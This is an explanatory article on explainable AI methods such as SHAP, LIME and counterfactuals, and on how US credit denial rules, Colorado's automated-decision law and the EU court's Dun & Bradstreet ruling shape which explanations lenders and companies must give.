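# Explainable AI in credit, health, hiring and criminal justice: how law and ethics decide which explanation methods fit

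## What it means to explain a machine's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the output of automated systems understandable to people. It matters most where a model (a formula or program fitted to past data) helps to decide something about a person, such as whether they get a loan or a job interview, whether their scan shows cancer, or how long their prison term should be. That person is called the decision subject. The model's workings also matter to its developers, to the auditors and courts that check it, and to the domain experts who use it, such as doctors, underwriters and caseworkers.

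An interpretable model needs little explaining because it is simple enough for a person to follow how the inputs produce the output. People cannot follow an opaque model, either because it is complex or because its owner keeps it secret. For opaque models, researchers have developed separate methods that produce post-hoc explanations, which are accounts of a model's output made after the model has been built.

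Unlike the model's own formula, a post-hoc explanation can misdescribe the model. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2026) separates "introspective" explanations, which come from the process that made the decision, from "post-hoc rationalisation", which comes from observing that process from outside. Sheh and Monteath think a plausible story is enough when a service robot takes an odd route, but not for finding faults or holding someone to account. They add that the reader may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have been given.

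### One lender, several explanations

An invented lender shows how the main kinds of explanation work. It scores each applicant with this formula and approves anyone who reaches 60:

score = 30 + 0.5 × income in thousands − 5 × late payments + 2 × years of credit history

One applicant has an income of 40, two late payments and three years of history. The score is 30 + 20 − 10 + 6 = 46, and the lender refuses.

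This formula is a scorecard, a common form of interpretable model. A rule list is another. It applies if-then rules in a fixed order. The first might refuse anyone with more than three late payments, and the second might approve anyone else who earns over 70. An additive model also adds up one term per input, as a scorecard does, but each term can follow a curve, so a rise in income from 20 to 30 can count for more than a rise from 120 to 130. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. That is true, but an applicant who asks "why me?" wants something more specific than a list of weights.

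A feature attribution assigns each input a positive or negative contribution to one output. It does this by comparing the person the decision is about with a baseline, which is a reference person or group. Here the baseline is the lender's average applicant.

| Input | This applicant | Average applicant | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 60 | +0.5 | −10 |
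| Late payments | 2 | 1 | −5 | −5 |
| Years of history | 3 | 6 | +2 | −6 |
| Score | 46 | 67 | | −21 |

Each contribution is the weight times the distance from the average, and the three add up to the whole gap of 21 points. Dividing the gap is this easy only because the formula is a plain sum. Where inputs interact, the usual tool is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, introduce it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up for work. To work out one employee's due, take every possible group of the others, note how much profit rises when this employee joins, and average the rises. For a model, inputs replace employees and the output replaces profit:

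$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here D is the set of all inputs, and S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out input i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S take the applicant's values and the rest take the baseline's. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

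Suppose the lender adds a six-point penalty for anyone who earns under 50 and has two or more late payments, so the applicant now scores 40. The method starts from the average applicant and switches in this applicant's values one at a time. The penalty appears only once both income and late payments have been switched in, so the method attributes it to whichever came second. Each comes second in half of the possible orders, so each gets an extra −3. The contributions become −13, −8 and −6, which again account for the whole gap.

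Lundberg and Lee, who introduced the SHAP method for computing such values, showed that no other additive attribution has both this adding-up property and two others: an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model comes to depend on it more. Computing exact values takes many calculations. A model with 20 inputs has more than half a million groups to try for each input, so general-purpose SHAP software estimates the values from samples.

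The baseline can change the result completely. Under the original formula, someone with zero income, no late payments and no credit history scores 30. Compared with that person, the applicant gets +20 from income. Income was the main reason for refusal but is now the main point in the applicant's favour, though the model has not changed. In a starker case from Chen and colleagues, being male contributes either 0 or −10, depending only on whether the data code men as 0 or as 1. In US lending, the choice of baseline can affect which reasons a lender gives a refused applicant.

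LIME, the other widely used attribution method, approximates the opaque model near a single case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, make many altered copies of the case, run the opaque model on each, and fit a small linear model to the results, giving the closest copies the most weight. The linear model's coefficients are the explanation, which holds only near that case. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that it is hard to verify that nothing is missing from the explanation, because its terms do not sum to the difference between the output and a baseline.

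A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the decision, rather than how much each input contributed to it. The applicant is 14 points short, so an income of 68 would bring approval. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed using such explanations to understand a decision, contest it or alter future ones. The lender can give one without revealing the formula, and there is usually more than one to give. Ten years of credit history would also bring approval, as would an income of 48 with no late payments. A clean payment record alone would not, since it brings the score only to 56.

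An image has no short list of named inputs, so feature attribution takes the form of a saliency map, which colours the pixels or patches that moved the output most. Some methods calculate how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, while LIME greys out whole patches and measures the effect. Sheh and Monteath class these maps as explanations of which attributes counted, as opposed to how the model used them. A radiologist who sees a bright patch over a lung cannot tell from the map whether the model responded to the shape of a shadow, its texture or a label that happened to be there. A decision tree would show how the model used the attributes, because it sets out each test in order.

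Language models can also explain decisions in ordinary sentences, either by turning another method's numbers into prose or by making the decision themselves and then giving reasons for it. In the credit-risk system described in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), the language model receives only the top four of 17 inputs. The top five account for 67.4% of the total attribution, and it takes eight to reach 80%. The narrative therefore leaves out about a third or more of what moved the score, whether or not the prose is reliable.

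### Faithful, stable, actionable

A faithful explanation matches what the model did, rather than only sounding plausible. Faithfulness is hard to measure. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) put eight published measures into a common form and show that three well-known ones can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One measure tests whether the inputs an explanation names are enough to support the output, and another tests whether the output depends on them.

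The lender shows how these come apart. Take "your income" as the stated reason for refusal. Keep the applicant's income, set the other two inputs to the average, and the score is 57. The lender still refuses, so low income is enough by itself. Now set income to the average and keep the applicant's other values. The score is 56 and the lender refuses again, so the refusal does not depend on income. (The published measures track changes in the score and not the final decision, but the conflict is of the same sort.)

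Shanklin and colleagues conclude that neither measure is wrong. In their view, "faithful" has no definite meaning until it is clear what the explanation is meant to claim, and that depends on the setting: the form the explanation takes, the rules on what it must disclose and the purpose of disclosing it. This seems right, and it makes law and ethics part of a choice that looks technical.

An explanation is stable if it stays the same when someone reruns the method or changes the input in a way that should not matter. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same model and the same cases, drawing a new background sample of 100 people each time. For one refusal in a German credit data set, the first run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the second ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest.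 On a larger credit data set, with a neural network, the top-ranked input differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs.

The problem varies by data set. With the same kind of network on the German data and on a diabetes data set, the leading input kept first place in about 96 to 97% of runs. Confident predictions did not always have stable explanations. Stable explanations can also be unfaithful. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random background people with a few cluster averages, the results became much more stable, but on the larger credit data set the top three inputs then differed from those computed with the full background data by more than the study's threshold in 78 to 90% of comparisons.

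LIME's output varies from run to run even when nothing else changes. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested how grouping a model's numerical inputs into bands affects that output. With five or more bands, the change was no larger than the variation between two ordinary runs. The top three inputs kept their places in the ranking, so someone who read only those would have seen no difference.

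An explanation is actionable if the decision subject can do something about what it names. A change that the decision subject can make and that would reverse the decision is called recourse. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) describe a rejected job applicant who learns that being three years younger would have secured an interview. The statement may be perfectly faithful, but it is useless as advice. The lender's counterfactuals are only slightly better, since one requires a 70% rise in income and another a wait of seven years. Huang and Grote also note that a counterfactual describes an end state but not the steps towards it, and that many ignore how one input affects another, as income affects savings.

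### The disagreement problem

Two sound methods can rank the lender's three inputs in opposite orders. Shapley values put income first, then credit history, then late payments. A LIME-style local linear fit would recover the formula's slopes: five points per late payment, two per year of history, and half a point per thousand of income. Ranked by size, the slopes put late payments first and income last. LIME software often rescales or groups the inputs beforehand, which can change the order again. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The Shapley values divide the difference between this applicant's score and the average applicant's score among the inputs, while the slopes give the effect of one more unit of each input.

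In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) named the problem of explanation methods contradicting each other. They interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work, and 21 had often run into it. Most said that two methods disagreed if they picked different top inputs, ranked those inputs differently or gave them opposite signs. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

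The researchers then ran six standard methods on four data sets, including one of German loan applicants and one of defendants whom COMPAS, a commercial tool, had scored for their risk of reoffending. On a neural network trained with the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings of the inputs for multiple defendants. The methods tended to disagree more when there were more inputs, and they disagreed at least as much on a neural network as on a simple regression. Disagreement also depended on what counted as an input. For images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered (a rank correlation of about 0.90), while two methods that score individual pixels showed almost no agreement (0.001).

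Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the methods compute different quantities, so asking which one is correct is usually a badly posed question. Suppose the lender's files also record rent, which rises with income. One version of the Shapley value fills in missing inputs in a way that respects this correlation, and it can give rent a share of the blame even though the formula contains no rent term. Another version ignores the correlation and gives rent none. Each result follows from the assumptions of its version. The argument is mathematically persuasive, but it offers little comfort to a decision subject, who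 normally receives one explanation without being told its assumptions.

Later work has found kinds of disagreement that Krishna and colleagues did not examine. The reruns by Hwang and colleagues show that a single method can give conflicting explanations. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, kept the method fixed and varied the model, using only cases on which all the models made the same prediction. Across 24 data sets and 93,510 comparisons, 35.4% of pairs gave substantially different SHAP rankings (a rank correlation below 0.5). Models built from decision trees agreed with each other far more than with a linear model. For COMPAS defendants whom both types rated high-risk, prior convictions contributed most to the tree-based model's prediction, while age contributed most to the linear model's.

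The results behind that average range from under 20% on a data set with four inputs to over 60% on one with 856. The study also reports perfect agreement between tree models retrained with different random seeds, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the software's default settings leave little or nothing for the seed to change. Two different models may also have reached the same answer in different ways, in which case both explanations are faithful. Even so, the result undermines the idea that the data determine a single set of reasons for a decision, whichever accurate model an institution buys.

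Whether two explanation methods agree also depends on how many of their top-ranked inputs one compares. In the credit-risk study *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten inputs overall, but LIME's first input was SHAP's eleventh. An analyst who sees the full list might not mind the difference, but the order determines which reasons an applicant is given when they receive only four.

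### Who needs an explanation, and for what

People want explanations for at least five purposes, and the same refusal calls for something different under each.

| Purpose | Who needs it | What would help, in the lender's case |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the model | Developers, validators | The weights, and attributions across many applicants |
| Supporting a professional | Underwriters, doctors, caseworkers | The −10, −5 and −6, beside the applicant's file |
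| Giving recourse | Decision subjects | "An income of 68 would bring approval" |
| Enabling contestation | Decision subjects, their lawyers and advocates | The inputs as recorded, and whether an improper one changed the result |
| Proving compliance | Compliance officers, auditors, regulators | A record from which to reconstruct the decision later |

Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to check a text classifier that sorted online posts into Christian and atheist groups. The classifier was right 94% of the time on test data it had not been trained on, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with religion. Measuring accuracy had not revealed this. The word appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist group. A developer can use such an explanation even if it is rough, since it only has to point to something worth investigating.

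Professionals know the field but usually not the mathematics, and they have little time. In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) therefore call for explanations that fit the situation and are quick to use. The fraud-detection system described in *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026), for example, must score each transaction and explain the score within a total of 200 milliseconds. Its analysts want the few inputs that will help them decide whether to override a block. That short list is not enough for compliance officers, who want tamper-evident logs of the same decisions so that they can reconstruct the reasoning afterwards.

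Recourse and contestation are easily confused because both serve the decision subject. Recourse means changing oneself to obtain a better decision, while contestation means challenging a decision as mistaken or unlawful. Huang and Grote describe recourse as forward-looking and cooperative, since the applicant accepts that the model is sound and asks how to satisfy it next time. Contestation is backward-looking and adversarial, because the applicant suspects an error in a past decision and the institution may prefer that nobody finds it.

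One counterfactual cannot be expected to both give useful advice and provide evidence of discrimination. Useful advice names things a person can change, such as income, while evidence of discrimination usually concerns things a person cannot readily change, such as race or age. An institution that chooses which counterfactual to provide can therefore choose one that reveals no discrimination. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected job applicant, Kenji, who would not have been rejected if he had one more year of experience, or if he were white. Only the second fact gives him grounds for a challenge. They propose letting people affected by a decision ask the model a limited number of their own what-if questions.

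Even a faithful explanation can miss some errors. Suppose the lender's applicant earns 70 but a clerk typed 40. With the correct income, the score is 61, which is an approval. "An income of 68 would bring approval" accurately describes how the model treated the recorded figures, and it might lead the applicant to the mistake, but only by luck. A copy of the recorded inputs would show the mistake immediately. Challenges can also be collective. In interviews on public-sector AI, *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) found support for explanations that let groups contest a whole system when its underlying policy is unfair or does not work.

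Dhar and colleagues match counterfactuals to professionals, validators and decision subjects, and attributions such as SHAP and LIME to developers and validators. If they are right, an institution that sends the people it turns down a list of SHAP's top inputs is giving laypeople an explanation suited to specialists. But the matching is a judgement about design, which they present as guidance rather than a test result.

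The setting narrows the choice further. In *Task 1*, a page of guidance on explaining AI-assisted decisions, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, advises organisations to start in most cases with the reasons for the decision and who is responsible for it, then consider the sector. For software that filters job applications, it adds an explanation of fairness, because applicants will want to know whether discrimination played a part. For software that helps radiologists find cancer, it puts safety and performance first, because a failure on an unfamiliar scan could do a patient catastrophic harm. The regulator also says that a system that sorts customer complaints for a luxury retailer needs far less explanation than one that sorts patients in a critical care unit.

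## The US credit denial letter

US lenders must give people reasons for refusing them credit, in a letter that lawyers call an adverse action notice. Congress added this requirement in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which it had passed in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status. The 1976 changes also banned discrimination on other grounds, including race, religion and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, now writes the detailed rules, called Regulation B, and publishes an official commentary on them.

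According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), Congress had two aims in requiring lenders to explain credit denials. Lenders who know they must explain a refusal should be less inclined to discriminate, and applicants who know the reasons can improve their credit or get a mistake corrected. One short letter therefore has to help with both recourse and contestation.

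### What the letter must contain

The duty applies to existing accounts as well as new loans. Closing an account, worsening its terms and declining to raise a credit limit are all adverse actions. A lender has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision after it receives the information it normally uses to decide. It must either give its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

Regulation B requires a lender to give the specific, principal reasons for a denial. The lender cannot simply cite its internal policy or say that the applicant missed the qualifying score. For the invented lender's applicant, "You scored 46 and needed 60" would be true but insufficient.

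The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. The reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored. The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant would see no link between it and repaying a loan. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough without adding that the period was too short. In effect, the lender must provide the top few entries of a feature attribution without the numbers and signs.

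Many lenders combine a score with human judgement, and the reasons they give for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the score but an underwriter refuses the loan, the reasons must come from what the underwriter reviewed. If the score is borderline and the underwriter then refuses, the reasons must come from both stages. If a rule automatically refuses anyone with a past bankruptcy, for example, the lender must name the bankruptcy. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the model can therefore put the wrong reasons in the letter, because the refusal may have come from an underwriter or an automatic rule.

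The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires a second explanation when the lender has relied on a credit report. The lender must disclose any credit score it used and up to four key factors that lowered that score, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) notes that the statute defines these factors as a list in order of importance. Neither this list nor the ECOA reasons can replace the other, because the factors explain the credit score and the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision. The FCRA also binds employers, landlords and insurers who use consumer reports, so it matters for job applicants' scores.

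### Two lawful baselines

The commentary lets lenders choose how to pick reasons from a scoring system and describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with a group's average points and select the factors with the largest shortfalls. The group is either all applicants or those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Lenders may also use any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either.

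These are feature attributions with two different baselines. The invented lender's average applicant has an income of 60, one late payment and six years of credit history. Suppose applicants who barely pass have an average income of 42, one late payment and seven years of history, which gives them a score of 30 + 21 − 5 + 14 = 60. They earn much less than the average applicant but pass because they have been borrowing for longer.

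| Comparison group | Group's score | Income | Late payments | Years of history | Total gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 67 | −10 | −5 | −6 | −21 |
| Those who just passed | 60 | −1 | −5 | −8 | −14 |

Changing the comparison group moves income from the main reason for refusal to the least important, and credit history to the top. Both calculations are correct, but the first compares this applicant with applicants in general, and the second with people who narrowly got the loan. The second seems closer to what a refused applicant wants to know, because the average applicant clears the pass mark by seven points and nobody has to score that high to be approved.

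With only three inputs, the lender could avoid the problem by listing all of them, but it is hard to call income a principal reason when it accounts for one point out of 14. A lender whose model has dozens of inputs has to leave most of them out of the letter, so the baseline can change which reasons appear as well as their order.

The choice of baseline also affects whether the applicant can spot a mistake. In the earlier example, a clerk typed an applicant's income of 70 as 40. If the lender compares applicants with the average, income comes first in the letter, and the applicant has a reason to query it. If the lender compares them with those who just passed, which better explains a near miss, and lists the two largest shortfalls, the letter includes only credit history and late payments. Both are recorded correctly, so nothing in the letter points to the income error that led to the denial.

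Neither letter is dependable as advice. An applicant who raised their income to the average of 60 would score 56 and be denied again. One who built up seven years of history would score 54, or 59 if they also had one fewer late payment. Regulation B does not require that fixing the listed problems would lead to approval. A lender could add a counterfactual, such as "an income of 68 would bring approval", but sending it instead of the reasons would be risky, because the counterfactual might not involve the largest shortfall.

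### What the rules mean for SHAP

A lender can make either comparison by hand with a scorecard, but usually needs software such as SHAP for an opaque model. The analyst then sets the baseline by choosing the background data. The obvious choice is the model's training records, which in lending mostly describe people who were approved, since nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

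Neither of the commentary's two accepted methods uses approved borrowers as the comparison group. Suppose the invented lender's approved borrowers average an income of 64, 0.2 late payments and seven years of history, for a score of 75. Compared with them, the refused applicant loses 12 points on income, nine on late payments and eight on history. This order, with late payments second, matches neither accepted method. Lawyers would have to decide whether a different order makes the results substantially dissimilar, but a lender that never chose its baseline would be badly placed to answer that question.

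The analyst can fix this by giving SHAP a background sample of applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, and using the same sample for every run. Drawing a new sample each time can cause the instability that Hwang and colleagues found.

When inputs interact, the baseline also changes how SHAP divides their joint effect. In the version of the formula with a six-point penalty for earning under 50 and having two or more late payments, SHAP split the penalty equally between the two inputs when the baseline was the average applicant. If the baseline is instead someone who earns 42 and has one late payment, SHAP assigns the whole penalty to late payments, because that person already earns under 50. The contributions become −1 for income, −11 for late payments and −8 for history. The main reason in the letter would change from income to late payments.

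The rule that reasons must relate to factors actually scored also helps a lender choose between the versions of the Shapley value that Sarpong and Commey compared. One version can attribute a denial to an applicant's rent even when the formula has no rent term, so it would be hard to defend in a denial letter.

Finally, the lender must decide how to group inputs. A model might use five measures of late payment over different periods, each lowering the applicant's score by one point. None would reach the top of the list, although together they lower the score as much as a single five-point input would. Shapley values can be added, so the lender can combine the five into one reason. But too broad a group makes the letter vague. According to an example in Regulation B that the CFPB cites, a lender that considers only bank references should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient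 credit references".

### Scorecards and monotonic constraints

The commentary seems to have been written with scorecards in mind, since it refers to the applicant's score on each factor, and a scorecard gives each factor its own points. In a model with interactions, a factor has no score of its own until someone chooses a method for assigning one. A lender that uses a scorecard doesn't have to choose such a method or show that it is accurate.

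Machine learning can find nonlinear relationships and interactions in past data without anyone having to specify them. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* reports that this is perceived to make credit decisions faster and more accurate. But some of the patterns can lead to odd denial letters. Suppose that, among a lender's past customers, people with no late payments were often new to credit and defaulted more than people with one. An unconstrained model could learn to take points off for having no late payments. An applicant who had never paid late might then receive a letter that gives "late payments" as a reason for refusal.

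A monotonic constraint prevents this by forcing the score to move in only one direction as an input rises, with everything else held the same. An extra late payment can then never raise the score, and extra income can never lower it. Many credit models add together the outputs of hundreds of small decision trees. The training software for these models enforces the constraint by rejecting any branch that would break the required order.

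This matters because lenders may leave the direction out of their reasons. Someone who reads "late payments" will assume that they have too many. Monotonic constraints make that assumption safe. If the applicant is at least as good as the comparison person on an input, replacing the comparison person's value with the applicant's can never lower the score, whatever the other inputs are. The Shapley value averages such changes, so it cannot be negative either. The constraints therefore guarantee that every reason in the letter is something on which the applicant did worse than the comparison person, a guarantee that an unconstrained model lacks.

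Constraints also make advice safer, since an applicant who pays off a debt will not be penalised for it. They can reduce accuracy where the real pattern rises and then falls, as it may for the number of credit cards someone holds. They do not make a model interpretable, though. The six-point penalty above satisfies every sensible constraint, but the main reason still depends on the baseline.

### Testing the explanation tools

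A lender that keeps an opaque model has to find out whether its explanation software is accurate. FinRegLab, a nonprofit research centre, studied this with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school, and summarised the study in *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023). The researchers evaluated tools from seven financial technology companies and open-source tools, including SHAP, for fidelity, consistency and usability for the tasks that lending law requires (*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*). The 2023 summary acknowledges JPMorgan Chase, a large lender, as one of the funders.

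Judging the tools on legal tasks is better than scoring them on a general measure of faithfulness because, as Shanklin and colleagues argued, whether an explanation is faithful depends on what it is meant to claim. For denial letters, a tester would first have to choose the baseline, the group the applicant is compared with. A tool that ranks income first for the invented applicant is right if that group is all applicants and wrong if it is only those who just passed.

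Vendors also run tests. Zest AI, which supplies machine learning models for underwriting, reports in *Model explainability reexplained* (2025) that its own experiment confirmed the accuracy of its explanations. It contrasts its technique with "post hoc" methods and disputes the view that lenders should use only interpretable models. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence that the product works. The paper's warning that inferior methods can lead to inaccurate notices is easier to accept, because the examples above show how easily that happens.

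### The guidance on complex models, and its withdrawal

For three years the CFPB had explicit guidance on opaque models. In its 2022 circular, the bureau said that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot identify the reasons for a refusal, and that failing to understand one's own model is no defence. In an endnote, it added that post-hoc explanations approximate the model and that the lender must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models.

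The 2023 circular dealt with vague reasons. The government publishes sample letters with a checklist of common reasons, and some lenders were tempted to tick the closest one. The CFPB said that this breaks the law if the closest reason is not the true one. If an algorithm marks someone down for their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be inadequate. "Purchasing history" would probably be inadequate too if the lender cut a customer's credit limit because of where they shopped. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission had already accused CompuCredit, a credit card company, of limiting customers' credit partly because they had used places such as pawn shops and nightclubs.

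In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the bureau said that it would keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, that it needed less guidance because it was cutting back enforcement, and that nobody had a strong claim to rely on non-binding documents. It did not say that either circular was wrong, and it left open the possibility of reissuing some of the withdrawn documents.

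The legal duty did not change. The statute requires specific reasons, and the official commentary requires that they accurately describe the factors scored. The circulars mostly quoted these texts, neither of which makes an exception for complex models. Lenders lost the bureau's worked examples and its clear statement about validating post-hoc explanations, but a court could reach the same conclusions without them.

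Enforcement may have changed more. The CFPB said it would limit its work to what statutes require, and it pointed to other federal and state bodies with overlapping powers. A lender that sends inaccurate letters may now face more risk from a state attorney general or a private lawsuit than from the CFPB.

### Disparate impact leaves Regulation B

The bureau next changed the law on discrimination. Since 1977 Regulation B had recognised disparate impact as the "effects test". Under this test, a neutral rule could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group more than others, unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well by means with less unequal effects.

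In April 2026, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the effects test. The bureau reasoned that ECOA lacks the language about effects that courts have relied on in other statutes, and that the old rule rested on congressional reports rather than the act's text. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the point. The bureau received about 64,500 comments and adopted the rule as proposed, effective 21 July.

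A lender can still break the new rule by using neutral factors if it designs or applies them as proxies to favour or disadvantage a protected group. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) is an advocacy group that opposes the change. Its *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* sets out the old and new wording side by side and confirms that the section on adverse action notices is unchanged.

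The change does affect which explanations lenders have reason to produce. Suppose applicants from one national group average three years of US credit history and everyone else averages eight. At two points a year, the history term lowers that group's average score by ten points relative to everyone else's. Someone would have to compare attributions across groups to find this gap, because each denied applicant sees only "length of credit history". Under the effects test, the lender would then have to justify the term and consider whether a model with less weight on history would predict repayment as well. Under the new rule, a challenger needs evidence of intent that a SHAP chart cannot supply, such as records of why the lender included the factor.

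*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* focused mainly on the search for less discriminatory models, which it called a key component of fair lending requirements. If the April rule stands, that search has lost much of its federal basis outside housing. Outsiders will also have less data, because another rule, of 1 May 2026, removed denial reasons from the small-business lending data the government had planned to collect, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*.

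Two lawsuits seek to overturn the April rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed the first in Washington, DC, arguing among other things that the rule contradicts the statute and that the bureau did not properly answer comments. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second on 29 October 2026. NCLC, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). Judges will interpret ECOA themselves, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies on such questions.

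Other laws still allow disparate impact claims. The Supreme Court upheld such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, so borrowers can still bring them over mortgages. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states with strong laws of their own, and New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that unequal outcomes may still be unlawful there.

Massachusetts has applied this approach to an AI model. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student lender. She alleged that the company had not done enough to prevent its underwriting model from disadvantaging Black and Hispanic applicants. One of the inputs at issue was the loan default rate among former students of the applicant's college. A lender could accurately name that factor in a denial letter without telling the applicant anything about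 its effect on different groups.

### Colorado's additional rights

From January 2027, Colorado's SB 26-189 will give people rights that the federal letter does not, though a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the act. The act, signed on 14 May 2026, replaces the state's earlier, broader AI law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). It covers automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers.

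According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, an organisation using the tool must give the person a plain-language description of the tool's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The person can also request the personal data that the tool used, have factual errors corrected and ask for a human to reconsider the decision. The attorney general must issue rules by 1 January 2027 to clarify the disclosures.

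The human reviewer also needs an explanation. The reviewer must have the authority to override the result, must look at the underlying evidence and may not just defer to the system. According to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology*, the reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's principal factors, intended use and limitations. An underwriter reconsidering the invented applicant's case would find the −1, −5 and −8, the comparison group behind them and the original documents more useful than a bare list of reasons.

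The act requires organisations to offer the review only where it is commercially reasonable, and only the state can enforce the law, so a refused applicant cannot sue under it. But for lenders within its scope, the right to see and correct data means the applicant with the mistyped income could find the error even if the choice of baseline kept income out of the denial letter.

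## A credit score before the EU's highest court

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from a privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes an important decision about them. The GDPR does not list what that information must contain, and lawyers disagreed for years about whether it covered the reasons for an individual's own result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, ruled that it does. The case began with a phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

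### The refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, known in the court papers as CK, because an automated credit check had found that she could not afford it. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had run the check. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of the check. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

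The company had told CK that it gave "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how the company had predicted her behaviour. The ruling became final, but the company disclosed nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough. CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court.

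That court appointed an expert to work out exactly what the company had to hand over. The expert said it had to disclose at least CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value each factor took in her case, and the bands within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the explanation.

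The information that the company gave CK, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation she received lacked detail and seems to have described a different calculation from the one used to refuse her. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful information" includes, whether the person must be able to verify it, and what happens when a company claims that it is secret.

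### What the company must explain

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 gives people the right to "meaningful information" about such decisions.

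The judges held that the main purpose of the information is to let people use their Article 22 rights, since nobody can effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. They also compared translations of the GDPR. The word for "meaningful" is closer to "useful" in Dutch and Portuguese, "relevant" in Romanian and "important" in Spanish and Polish. They decided that these meanings complement one another.

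They concluded that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to reach her result. The company must explain this concisely and plainly enough for her to understand which of her data it used, even if its model is complicated. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The formula on the expert's list would therefore not have satisfied the duty by itself.

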